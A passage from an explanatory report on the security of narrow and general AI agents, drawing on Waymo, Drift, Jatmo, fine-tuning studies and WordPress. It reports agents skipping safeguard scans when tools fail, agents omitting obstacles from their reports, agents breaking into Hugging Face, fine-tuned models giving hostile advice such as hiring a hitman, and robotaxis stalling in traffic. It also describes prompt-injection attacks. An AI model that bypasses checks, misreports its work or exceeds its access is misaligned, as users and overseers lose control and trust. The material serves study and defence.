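An organisation can avoid much of this work by building its narrow agent on a shared platform, whose owner does the repairs. Salesforce responded to the ForcedLeak flaw by changing its own services so that agents could send output only to trusted addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). Customers did not have to find the flaw or edit any code. By contrast, developers who had copied the SQLite connector got only a checklist from Trend Micro.

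Central control also helped end the Drift thefts. Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel the Salesforce tokens of every Drift customer at once, including those who had noticed nothing. But some customers had connected Drift to other services using API keys, which are passwords that one program uses to log into another. Salesloft could not cancel those keys, so it asked customers to cancel them in each service.

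The same control made the interruption larger. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's separate sales platform as a precaution, although investigators found only limited reconnaissance there. Users of that platform could no longer import Salesforce records or update them from Salesloft. Salesforce later restored that connection but kept Drift disconnected, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Salesloft also took Drift offline on 5 September, and the chatbot stayed off customers' websites until at least 16 September. A break-in at Salesloft would not have taken down a chatbot that a company ran itself.

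A thief who breaks into a shared platform can take every customer's keys, as with the ten agents on one vendor's service. Suppose 700 companies each face a 5% yearly risk of a break-in if they run their own chatbots, or a 1% risk if they all use one vendor. On average, thieves would get into 35 companies a year with separate chatbots and 7 with the shared vendor. Each company is safer with the vendor, even though a single break-in there affects all 700.

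This advantage shrinks if the vendor's collection of keys attracts more capable thieves. Someone who would not spend five months breaking into one company's chatbot may do it to get data from 700 companies. McHire also shows that a vendor can neglect basic maintenance for years, and its customers may have no way of knowing.

Customers can limit the damage from a vendor's failure by giving the vendor narrow tokens that expire soon. They also need to cancel those tokens when they stop using the product. Salesloft has since announced that it will phase out Drift and refer its customers to another company. Any access that a customer forgets to cancel could become a security risk like the test account from 2019.

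## When a task leaves the plan: Waymo and office agents

Even a well-maintained system can face situations its designers did not foresee, and a system that fails in them is brittle. Narrow systems may be more brittle than general ones, because their designers prepared them for fewer situations. Brittleness does little harm if the system simply stops. For example, the policy bot can reply that it doesn't know when an employee asks about something missing from its folder.

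Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argued for specialised systems in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* (New York Times, 2025). He cited studies in which generative AI deceived its operators, tried to blackmail people or responded in a way that could lead to murder. He argued that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driving software "won't misbehave that way because their operating parameters are much narrower."

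A wrong AlphaFold prediction does no harm until a scientist relies on it, but Waymo's software drives taxis with nobody at the wheel, so its mistakes can hurt people immediately.

### How a driverless car should fail

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* regulations define two engineering terms for the limits of a driving system. The operational design domain is the set of conditions the system is built for, such as certain types of road, weather or times of day. The minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The system should bring the car to that state if the car leaves its domain or an important part fails. A remote assistant may also help by sending the car advice or a new goal, but this person does not steer or brake.

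The domain resembles a narrow agent's job description, but it is harder to enforce than an allowlist. Utah's renewal software can reject a drug that is not on its list, leaving the patient's prescription unchanged. A car that is already in a situation outside its domain has to recognise the problem and then find somewhere safe to stop.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has a very good safety record on ordinary streets. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77). Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less common.

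An outside study also found a reduction in crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 64 crashes serious enough for a police report over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but the study counted a different set of crashes.

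The 82% can't show how Waymo's cars compare with people on freeways, because the human benchmark leaves freeways out. The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so a car that blocks a fire engine without touching anything does not affect the figure. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles from several years ago may reveal little about today's cars (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

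This kind of evidence is possible because the agent has only one job. Researchers can count a driving system's crashes and compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. A similar figure would be much harder to produce for a general assistant, whose users might ask it to do anything.

### Stopped cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's designers had planned for dark lights by having the cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

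Sometimes, though, a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The Voice SF, covering a city hearing on the outage, reported that the cars performed well at first but sent more of these requests as the evening went on. The assistants fell behind, and cars waited in the street.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's own data, though some cars may have stopped more than once. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand.

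At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes before reaching a Waymo representative.

Each car was following a cautious rule. Driverless cars generally stop when they are unsure (Fortune, 2025). Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when it had fewer cars, and the requests had worked in smaller outages. The designers had foreseen a dark traffic light but had not prepared for so many cars needing help at once.

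A small increase in requests can cause long delays. Suppose 30 remote operators each answer one request a minute. If 20 requests arrive each minute, cars hardly wait. If 40 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 20 minutes. These figures are illustrative, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car.

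Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, thinks the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car shouldn't qualify as highly automated if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking each other. To clear such a jam, remote assistants may need to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

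California's updated rules treat a stopped driverless car as a possible hazard in some places. Automotive Fleet reports that the cars must leave an area that officials have closed for an emergency. A company whose cars stay may lose some or all of its permit.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the queue, but a person will check fewer of the crossings, so the change is safe only if the cars' judgement at dark junctions is good enough.

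### Cars that failed to stop

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones instead of stopping. The state restricted the service, and Waymo made changes and paused freeway rides nationwide. It gradually brought them back from late July.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Sataua reports that Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

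California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the operations an "imminent hazard" because cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. Under state regulations, an imminent hazard is one that is substantially likely to cause severe injury before officials could finish investigating. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

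A plan to stop safely works only if the system detects that it should stop. If the driving software classifies a closed lane as open, nothing triggers it to slow down or call an assistant. Utah's renewal system has the same weakness when a patient's kidneys are failing but the pharmacy record looks normal.

The narrow domain did make it easier for officials to respond. California could remove freeways from the service and leave the rest in place, much as Utah could remove one drug from a list. Waymo's cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

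These failures don't contradict Marcus, because he was writing about deception and blackmail, and the cars did neither. Narrow operating parameters rule out some kinds of misbehaviour, but they don't make the remaining actions safe, and a car can still drive into a construction zone.

### Office agents that skip a safeguard

An office agent can usually stop without putting anyone in danger. If it can't upload a report, the report stays where it is. But an agent built on a language model may look for another way to finish the task.

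*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a safeguard breaks. In one example, an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information, check that it has authorisation and then upload the file. The scanner is unavailable, so the agent uploads the report unscanned. The user gets the result they asked for, but confidential data may have left the company.

An attacker could cause this without a prompt injection. If several programs share a limited number of scans, an attacker who controls one program can use them all up. The agent then skips the scan without being instructed to.

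The researchers gave seven models 12 tasks in which the agent had to back up a file before changing it, scan a file before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database. They ran each task with everything working, with random faults, and with faults aimed at the safeguard. They judged the 756 runs by what happened to the files and databases, not by what the agents said they had done.

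| Condition | Runs with a missing safeguard | Runs in which the agent dropped it after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Everything working | 33.5% | none |
| Random faults | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Faults aimed at the safeguard | 49.4% | 16.5% |

In the first row, a third of the runs went ahead without the safeguard even when nothing was broken. GPT-4.1 mini ignored it from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults, while DeepSeek Flash kept it in all 36. Agents dropped a safeguard after a fault in 50 runs and still completed the task in 39 of them, which a company that measured only completed tasks would count as successes.

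Clearer error messages made little difference. In a second experiment with four models, the researchers varied the status that the safeguard reported. Agents dropped the safeguard in 30% of runs when the reported status was failed, 31% when it was incomplete and 34% when it was unknown. In 68 runs, an agent confirmed with a signature check that the safeguard was not in place and still went ahead.

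Some agents dropped the safeguard more often when it could fail repeatedly. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 7 of 36 runs when the safeguard could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

The OpenAI models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may have lower rates. Age is unlikely to fully explain the rates, though, because DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in 2026.

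### Blocking the detour

Ma and colleagues then moved the rule into ordinary software. Before each upload, file change or query, the software checked whether the safeguard was in place for that file or database. If the agent had edited a report since the scan, for instance, the old scan no longer counted.

Agents bypassed a safeguard 97 times across 864 runs, always in runs without this software. A correctly built check should prevent every bypass, since the agent can reach the file or database only through the check. The result doesn't cover tools that someone forgets to connect to the check.

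With blocking alone, GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks when the safeguard failed. In other runs, the software also told the agent what was missing and how to provide it, for example by making an exact copy of the file when the backup service was down. GPT-4o mini then completed 21 of 33 tasks safely, and DeepSeek Flash rose from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The agents had the same tools in both cases, so the improvement came from better guidance.

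This suggests that designers should provide a safe alternative for the faults they can predict. For example, if an agent's scanner fails, an approved second scanner would let it continue the task without skipping the scan.

### Obstacles the agent doesn't mention

An agent can also leave the user with a false impression without breaking any rule. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that, in two of its tests, its new GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The same models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. So an agent can get better at staying within its limits while getting worse at reporting what it could not do. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce the omissions.

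Suppose a manager asks an agent for total sales across twelve branches, and the agent can't open one branch's spreadsheet. It could respond in three ways.

| Response | What the agent does | Does a fixed tool set rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | Names the missing branch and asks what to do | No |
| Improvise | Searches a colleague's private folder for a copy | Yes, if its tools can open only the sales folder |
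| Carry on silently | Gives the total for eleven branches as the total for twelve | No |

Stopping delays the manager, but it leaves the decision with someone who may know why the file is missing. Improvising could avoid the delay and is sometimes harmless. If the sales folder contains a backup of the missing spreadsheet, for example, the agent can use it and tell the manager. Carrying on silently is the worst of the three options here, because the manager may set a budget from the wrong total and has no reason to check it.

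A fixed tool set prevents an agent from improvising only when the improvised step needs a tool or permission that the agent lacks. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list could not have done so without access to other customers' bookings. General agents can improvise in far more ways, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But even an agent with only a scanner and an upload tool can skip the scan, unless the upload tool blocks unscanned files.

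Restricting an agent's tools can't prevent a silent omission, because the agent can leave something out of its reply without using a tool. Ordinary software can make omissions easier to notice. The program that opens the spreadsheets can record which ones failed to open and print that list beneath the agent's answer. The manager would then see that a branch was missing even if the agent didn't mention it. The list wouldn't help if the agent opened all twelve spreadsheets but misread one.

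### Making it safe to stop

Office agents can also stop in the wrong place. Suppose an agent has to move a traveller to a later flight. It cancels the original booking, then finds the later flight is full. If it stops there, the traveller has no seat. The agent should reserve the new seat before cancelling the old one, so that the traveller still has a flight if the task fails at any point. Designers can enforce this by making the cancellation tool require a confirmed replacement.

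The agent also needs someone to report to. Otherwise the user may be left without help, as some Utah patients may have been when their renewal requests went unfinished. Many agents can also need help at once. If a shared scanning service fails, every agent that depends on it may stop within minutes and send its questions to the same few employees. A company could prepare by deciding which requests to answer first and which tasks can wait until the scanner works again. It could also keep the queue from growing by stopping its agents from starting new tasks that need the scanner.

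## Models trained for a single task

The limits described so far come from the software around the model. A designer can also narrow the model itself by training it for one task, so that it can do little else. A model that can only summarise reviews might ignore a planted instruction to send an email, because it never learned to follow instructions. This protection depends on which model the designer starts from, and the usual starting model provides little of it.

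### The argument for specialisation

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue that general systems are harder to secure. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks. Developers usually build such systems with very many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), training data from all over the web, and room for long inputs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think each of these helps attackers.

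Data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious examples in the training data, is harder to defend against in models with many parameters. The main defence is to discard examples that look unusual, but in these models legitimate examples also differ from each other in many ways, so a poisoned one stands out less. Varied training data also makes poisoned examples harder to spot. An example about bank transfers would look odd among translated novels, but not among text from across the web.

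A model that accepts longer inputs is easier to jailbreak, that is, to prompt into breaking its safety rules, because an attacker has more room to steer it.

Engineers can also test a module with one precisely defined job separately from the rest of the system, and sometimes prove that it is correct. SHA-256, for example, only computes a short fingerprint of a file. Researchers have studied it for decades, and a great deal of software relies on it. A precise job also makes it easier to apply least privilege, which means giving a module only the access it needs.

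The paper reviews other people's work and contains no experiments of its own. Its claims about parameters and mixed data rest mainly on mathematical results about learning algorithms. Experiments support the claim about long inputs, and the claim about modules comes from long experience with ordinary software. Most of this has little to do with hijacked agents, because poisoning happens during training and prompt injection happens afterwards.

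Another problem with the definition is that a translation service counts as specialised even if it runs on a model with trillions of parameters, because users can only ask it to translate. Such a service has all the weaknesses that El-Mhamdi and colleagues attribute to large models.

### The counterarguments they concede

Stein's paradox, a result in statistics, is one argument for generality. It concerns estimating three or more quantities from noisy data, even unrelated ones such as the rainfall in one city, the price of tea and the height of students. A method that uses all the data together has a lower expected total error than estimating each quantity from its own data, whatever the true values are. This suggests that a model trained on everything may beat a set of specialists.

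El-Mhamdi and colleagues find the argument compelling, but they reply that the combined method may need much more computing power and that the result assumes all the data are safe to learn from. An attacker who poisons one dataset can affect every estimate that draws on it.

They also accept that specialisation can go too far. Biologists use "hypertelia" for an organ that has grown until it hinders the animal, such as antlers too heavy for a deer. A model trained on one supplier's invoices could similarly fail when the supplier changes the layout.

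Finally, many tasks are hard to specify. A formal definition of a good translation might take more than a million lines of code, and people disagree about what a content moderator should remove. The comparison with SHA-256 is weak for language models because a company can check whether a fingerprint is correct but can't prove that a summary is fair.

### How Jatmo works

Developers first train a language model to continue text, which produces a base model. Most then use instruction tuning to teach it to follow instructions in its input. Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Jatmo* that a model without instruction tuning should ignore injected instructions.

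A review summariser was made by fine-tuning a base model (training it further on a smaller set of examples). The examples were product reviews paired with summaries written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an instruction-tuned model. The finished model receives only the reviews, with no instruction, because summarising is all it does. GPT-3.5 Turbo can be hijacked, but it saw only harmless reviews when writing the summaries.

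Piet and colleagues built models for seven tasks, including translation, summarising code and spotting toxic comments. With 400 training examples or fewer per task, the models' quality was within 2% of GPT-3.5's.

The researchers attacked the models with ten general-purpose injections from HackAPrompt, a public collection, and three that they wrote for each task. Each injection was an instruction to output only the word "HACKED", and they placed it at the start, at the end or at a random point in the middle of the input. The best injections succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5 and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. Only two of the 23,400 injected inputs worked against the Jatmo models.

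An attack counted as a success only if the reply contained nothing but that word. This rule probably excluded few successes, since a manual check of 3,900 attacks on the news summariser found only four partial ones. The small, fixed set of attacks is a larger limitation. Piet and colleagues acknowledged that more sophisticated attacks might work, and invited others to try.

### Stronger attacks on Jatmo-style models

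In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) tried a program that combines and varies injections to find ones that work. They trained three base models to summarise beauty product reviews and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same data for comparison. The injections told the models to add "pwned" to the summary or to reveal the date.

| Model | Starting point | Similarity to reference summaries (0 to 1) | Attack success rate |
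|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base model | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Base model | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | Base model | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction-tuned | 0.88 | 100% |

These rates are much higher than Jatmo's 0.5%, but the scoring counted attacks as successful more easily. The word "pwned" only had to appear at the end of the reply, and anything that looked like a date counted as revealing the date.

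Suri and McCrae think the base models had already learned some tendency to follow instructions from the web, where tutorials are full of commands such as "append" and "ignore". Another possibility is that training on one task also teaches a model to follow other kinds of instructions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that this can happen when base models are trained only on a narrow task, such as writing poems or solving maths problems.

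The models that wrote better summaries were also easier to hijack. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the comparison covered only four models and GPT-3.5 had written the reference summaries itself.

The last row, GPT-3.5, matters most for companies that fine-tune a commercial model. It had the same narrow training as the others, yet the attacks still succeeded every time. Piet and colleagues had predicted this because an instruction-tuned model can already carry out many other tasks.

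Jatmo is also hard to extend to agents. It needs a separate model for every task, and its models only turned one text into another. An agent that handles varied requests needs the ability to follow its user's instructions. Some of the same researchers later took a more general approach in *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues), which keeps the developer's prompt separate from the data instead of giving each task its own model.

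### Weaker refusals after fine-tuning

Developers also train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can undo some of this safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that got the worst rating.

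| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 inoffensive examples of total obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary requests and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The last two rows are more relevant to an honest company, because nobody designed those datasets to cause harm. Adding 250 examples of safe behaviour to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, which is still about four times the original model's rate. Adding 1,000 gave much the same result.

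Alpaca and Dolly cover many kinds of request, so they don't show what happens when a company trains a model for one job. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) came closer to this case in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models on harmless examples of using websites, then gave them ordinary and harmful web tasks.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
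|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after training. Llama refused much less often, but the other two refused slightly more often, so they must have completed more because they had become better at using websites. When the researchers trained models to write code instead, every model they tested completed more harmful tasks and refused fewer. Gemini 2.0 Flash's completion rate, for example, rose from 50% to 78%.

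The researchers restored many of the refusals by controlling how each reply began. When they made every reply from the fine-tuned Llama start with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks but completed less than half as many ordinary ones. With openings chosen by an automated search, the agent refused much more often than it did without them and stayed almost as useful.

These experiments test harmful requests from users, not prompt injections. A model's failure to refuse harmful requests matters most when strangers can give the agent instructions and the agent has the tools to carry them out.

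### Emergent misalignment

Training on bad examples can affect a model's behaviour well outside the task. Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A 2026 *Nature* paper by Betley, Warncke and colleagues describes the original experiment and newer ones.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws but didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When a user complained about her husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman. The rate of harmful or hostile answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

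Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the answers. Giving flawed code to someone who expects good code looks malicious, and the model may generalise from that.

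Other researchers have produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that the effect varies between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will go wrong.

A company that trains a model on its own clean records has little reason to expect this effect. One follow-up study that Betley and colleagues discuss found that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure before it appeared. But some companies' records may be that bad. If a firm's sales staff routinely misled customers, a model trained on their conversations might also behave badly outside sales. It is hard to say how likely this is, because most of the studies used data that other models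 had at least partly written.

Testing might also miss the problem. Misaligned answers were more common when a question was formatted like the training data, so a coding agent could pass a test in plain English and behave worse when writing code. The researchers also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the message.

### Why the starting model matters

Single-task training looks safe in Jatmo and dangerous in the fine-tuning studies, but they mostly start from different kinds of model. Jatmo adds one skill to a model that has not learned to follow instructions in general. A company that fine-tunes a commercial assistant starts with a model that can already do thousands of other things. The fine-tuned assistant can still follow an attacker's instructions, and it may refuse fewer of them than it did before.

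Starting from a base model doesn't rule out misalignment. Betley and colleagues also trained a base model on insecure code. It answered every question with code, as one would expect from a model with a single skill. But when they put the same questions inside a web programming task, it often gave misaligned answers, more often than an instruction-tuned version with the same training.

Most companies don't train their models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 agents in use and found that 14 ran on off-the-shelf models without further training. Five used fine-tuned models, and four of those five also used off-the-shelf ones. A typical narrow agent therefore runs on the same kind of model as a general assistant, with a prompt describing its job. This avoids the damage that fine-tuning can do to safety training, but the prompt does not remove the model's other abilities.

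### Small models in agents

Companies may still choose small models to save money. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, cites an estimate by Belcak and co-authors that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Belcak's group also estimated that small models could handle 40–70% of the calls to large models in three open agent systems.

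*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open models as agents, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. Without a defence, 16.7% of injections succeeded. In the two model families compared by size, the larger models were hijacked more often. This fits El-Mhamdi and colleagues' conclusion about large models, but probably for a different reason. An agent has to be fairly capable to carry out an attacker's task, and some of the smallest models struggled even with the user's task.

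Small models may do much worse when an attacker tailors the injection to them. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had a language model write and refine injections. These succeeded about 45% of the time against the small Qwen3-4B and 5% against GPT-5.

A small model can also weaken the software meant to contain it. Several defences have the agent's own model write the rules that the software enforces. In Progent, for example, the model writes a policy stating which tool calls to allow, and Xu and colleagues found that these policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. CaMeL, the system that has the model write a whole program in advance, stopped all but 20 of 13,935 attacks. But the small models often wrote programs that didn't run. For one model, this happened in up to 68% of attempts.

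Xu and colleagues' own defence, CapLite, enforces the rules outside the model. The model lists its actions before it reads any untrusted text, as in the plan-then-execute pattern, and ordinary code rejects any recipient, amount or web address that the user did not state. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded.

Agents using CapLite completed only 29% of their tasks under attack, compared with 50% for undefended agents. In many of the failures, the small model had left a necessary action off its list. CapLite also doesn't control the wording of messages or of the agent's final answer, so an attacker's false claim can still reach the user.

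A single-task model may be most useful as one part of such a design. In the map-reduce example, a Jatmo-style model could check whether a file is one of this month's invoices, because that job never changes and needs no tools. The surrounding software would limit what a hijacked copy could do, and the training should make hijacking rarer.

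## The security record of specialised and general software

Companies have used AI agents for only a few years, too short a time to show what happens to narrow agents as they age. People have run ordinary software for decades, both small, specialised programs and large platforms, and attackers have tried to break into both. That record shows which kinds of narrowness have protected people. It can't prove anything about language models, but it is relevant to agents because much of an agent is ordinary software.

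### WordPress and its plugins

WordPress is a program for running websites. One project maintains its core, which handles pages, users and settings. Site owners add plugins for particular jobs, such as a contact form or a shop, and each plugin is a narrower program with its own developer.

Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) counted 11,334 new vulnerabilities in WordPress software in 2025. Of these, 91% were in plugins and 9% were in themes, which control a site's appearance. Six were in the core, all low priority. Developers had not released fixes for 46% of the vulnerabilities by the time they became public. Patchstack sells protection against unpatched flaws, so it has an interest in showing that updates aren't enough.

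Plugins had about 10,300 flaws in total and the core had six, but the average plugin had fewer flaws than the core. The official directory alone offers around 60,000 plugins, which works out to about one flaw for every six plugins. The risk adds up because owners install many plugins. A site with twenty average ones would have had three or four new plugin flaws during the year.

Each of those flaws can be serious because a plugin runs with the same permissions as the core. A contact form plugin only needs to store messages, but WordPress doesn't stop its code from reading the customer list or creating an administrator account.

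Site owners also depend on each developer to fix flaws. In one weekly report, SolidWP, another security vendor, listed 159 newly disclosed flaws, 46 of which had no patch. WordPress can remove an abandoned plugin from its directory, but installed copies keep running. Attackers take advantage of this. By Patchstack's count, only four of the ten flaws they targeted most in 2025 were disclosed that year.

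### A serious flaw in the core

The WordPress core had a good year in 2025, but on 17 July 2026 the WordPress Security Team fixed two flaws that together let a stranger take over a site without a password. One allowed SQL injection through a setting that excludes certain authors from a search. WordPress normally cleaned that setting first, but the second flaw let an attacker get around this by sending a batch of requests that made WordPress match checks to the wrong requests. The attacker could then create an administrator account and upload a plugin containing their own code.

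Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that probing began at 23:29 UTC on the day of the release, with a clear injection attempt 13 minutes later. The University of Toronto's *CanSSOC advisory* (2026) reports that several attackers had succeeded within a week of the release. Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress, eventually blocked more than 11 million attempts.

Even so, Wordfence expects that most sites are no longer vulnerable, because WordPress forced automatic updates on the affected versions (*WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data*, 2026). A typical plugin flaw endangers far fewer sites, but its developer may take months to fix it or may have abandoned the plugin.

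The full attack worked only on versions released since December 2025. A general platform keeps gaining features, and new code brings new flaws. An unchanged plugin avoids that risk but keeps any existing flaws.

### Why vulnerability counts mislead

A public count of security flaws includes only those that someone found and reported, so it rises when people search harder as well as when software gets worse.

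Researchers can download a free WordPress plugin and read its code, but they usually have to buy a paid one, so fewer people examine the paid ones. In 2025 Patchstack ran a focused search of marketplaces that sell plugins and themes, and received 1,983 valid reports about paid or partly paid products. Of those flaws, 76% were exploitable in real attacks, compared with 36% of all the flaws Patchstack counted that year. More high-severity flaws came to light in 2025 than in the previous two years combined, largely because of these products. Many of those flaws probably already existed in 2024, when the count was lower.

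Suppose three contact-form plugins have the following flaws. The numbers are illustrative.

| Plugin | Actual flaws | Share that outsiders find | Public entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and popular | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Paid | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Bespoke, used by one company | 40 | 0% | 0 |

Judging by public entries, the bespoke plugin looks perfect and the free one looks worst, although the free one has half as many flaws as either of the others. If researchers then search the paid plugin as thoroughly as the free one, its public entries rise from 4 to 20, even though nobody has changed the code.

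Counting break-ins instead can make widely used software look less safe than it is. Suppose the free plugin runs on 100,000 sites and attackers break into 1% of them in a year, while the paid one runs on 2,000 sites and attackers break into 5%. The free plugin would have 1,000 break-ins and the paid one 100, even though a site with the free plugin was one-fifth as likely to be broken into.

A clean public record is therefore weak evidence that a bespoke agent is safe. Obscure code has had some protection because few attackers would spend weeks studying a program that only one company uses, but AI is making such programs easier to study. Eclypsium (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser during testing with Mozilla. The count reflects a better search rather than a decline in Firefox's quality, and attackers can use similar tools on programs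 that nobody would have bothered to examine by hand.

### qmail's forgotten assumption

Some small programs have earned their reputation for security under close examination. One example is qmail, a mail server that Daniel J. Bernstein wrote in the 1990s. Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in Qmail mail transport agent allows RCE* (2020) attributes qmail's reputation as one of the most secure programs partly to its simplicity and its separate modules, which don't trust one another. For example, one module receives messages from the internet and another delivers them to users.

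In 2005 the researcher Georgi Guninski reported three flaws in qmail. One concerned how it sets aside memory for text that keeps growing. The program stored the size as a 32-bit number, which goes back to zero after about 4 gigabytes. Bernstein rejected the report, arguing that nobody gives the receiving module gigabytes of memory, and left the code unchanged.

Fifteen years later, the security firm Qualys showed that the assumption did not hold for all of qmail. Its *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) explains that the receiving module did have a memory limit, only about 7 megabytes on Debian, a version of Linux. But the delivery module had the same flaw, and none of the qmail packages that Qualys examined limited that module's memory.

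Qualys sent a message with a header line of nearly 4 gigabytes. The delivery module tried to reserve about 4.5 gigabytes of memory, the length of the line plus an eighth. That number was too large for the counter, which wrapped round, so the module reserved only half a gigabyte. It then copied the whole line into that space and overwrote the memory next to it, which let Qualys run its own commands.

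The modular design still limited the damage. An attacker could run commands as almost any user of the machine, but not as root, the administrator account with full control.

Bernstein said he ran every qmail service with a memory limit of about 12 megabytes and recommended that others do the same. In a later message, Qualys said Bernstein thought the fault was in the scripts that start qmail, not in qmail itself. His limit would have stopped the attack, but whoever packaged qmail had to know that it relied on this limit and apply it to every module. A few extra lines in the program would have removed that dependence.

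Debian's package also included an add-on by another developer, written with less care than the original program, that checked whether a message's recipient existed. It should have rejected the strange address that the attack needed, but accepted it if the sender left off the domain name. The add-on also kept running as root, so a local user could use it to find out which files existed in private folders.

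### seL4 in a helicopter

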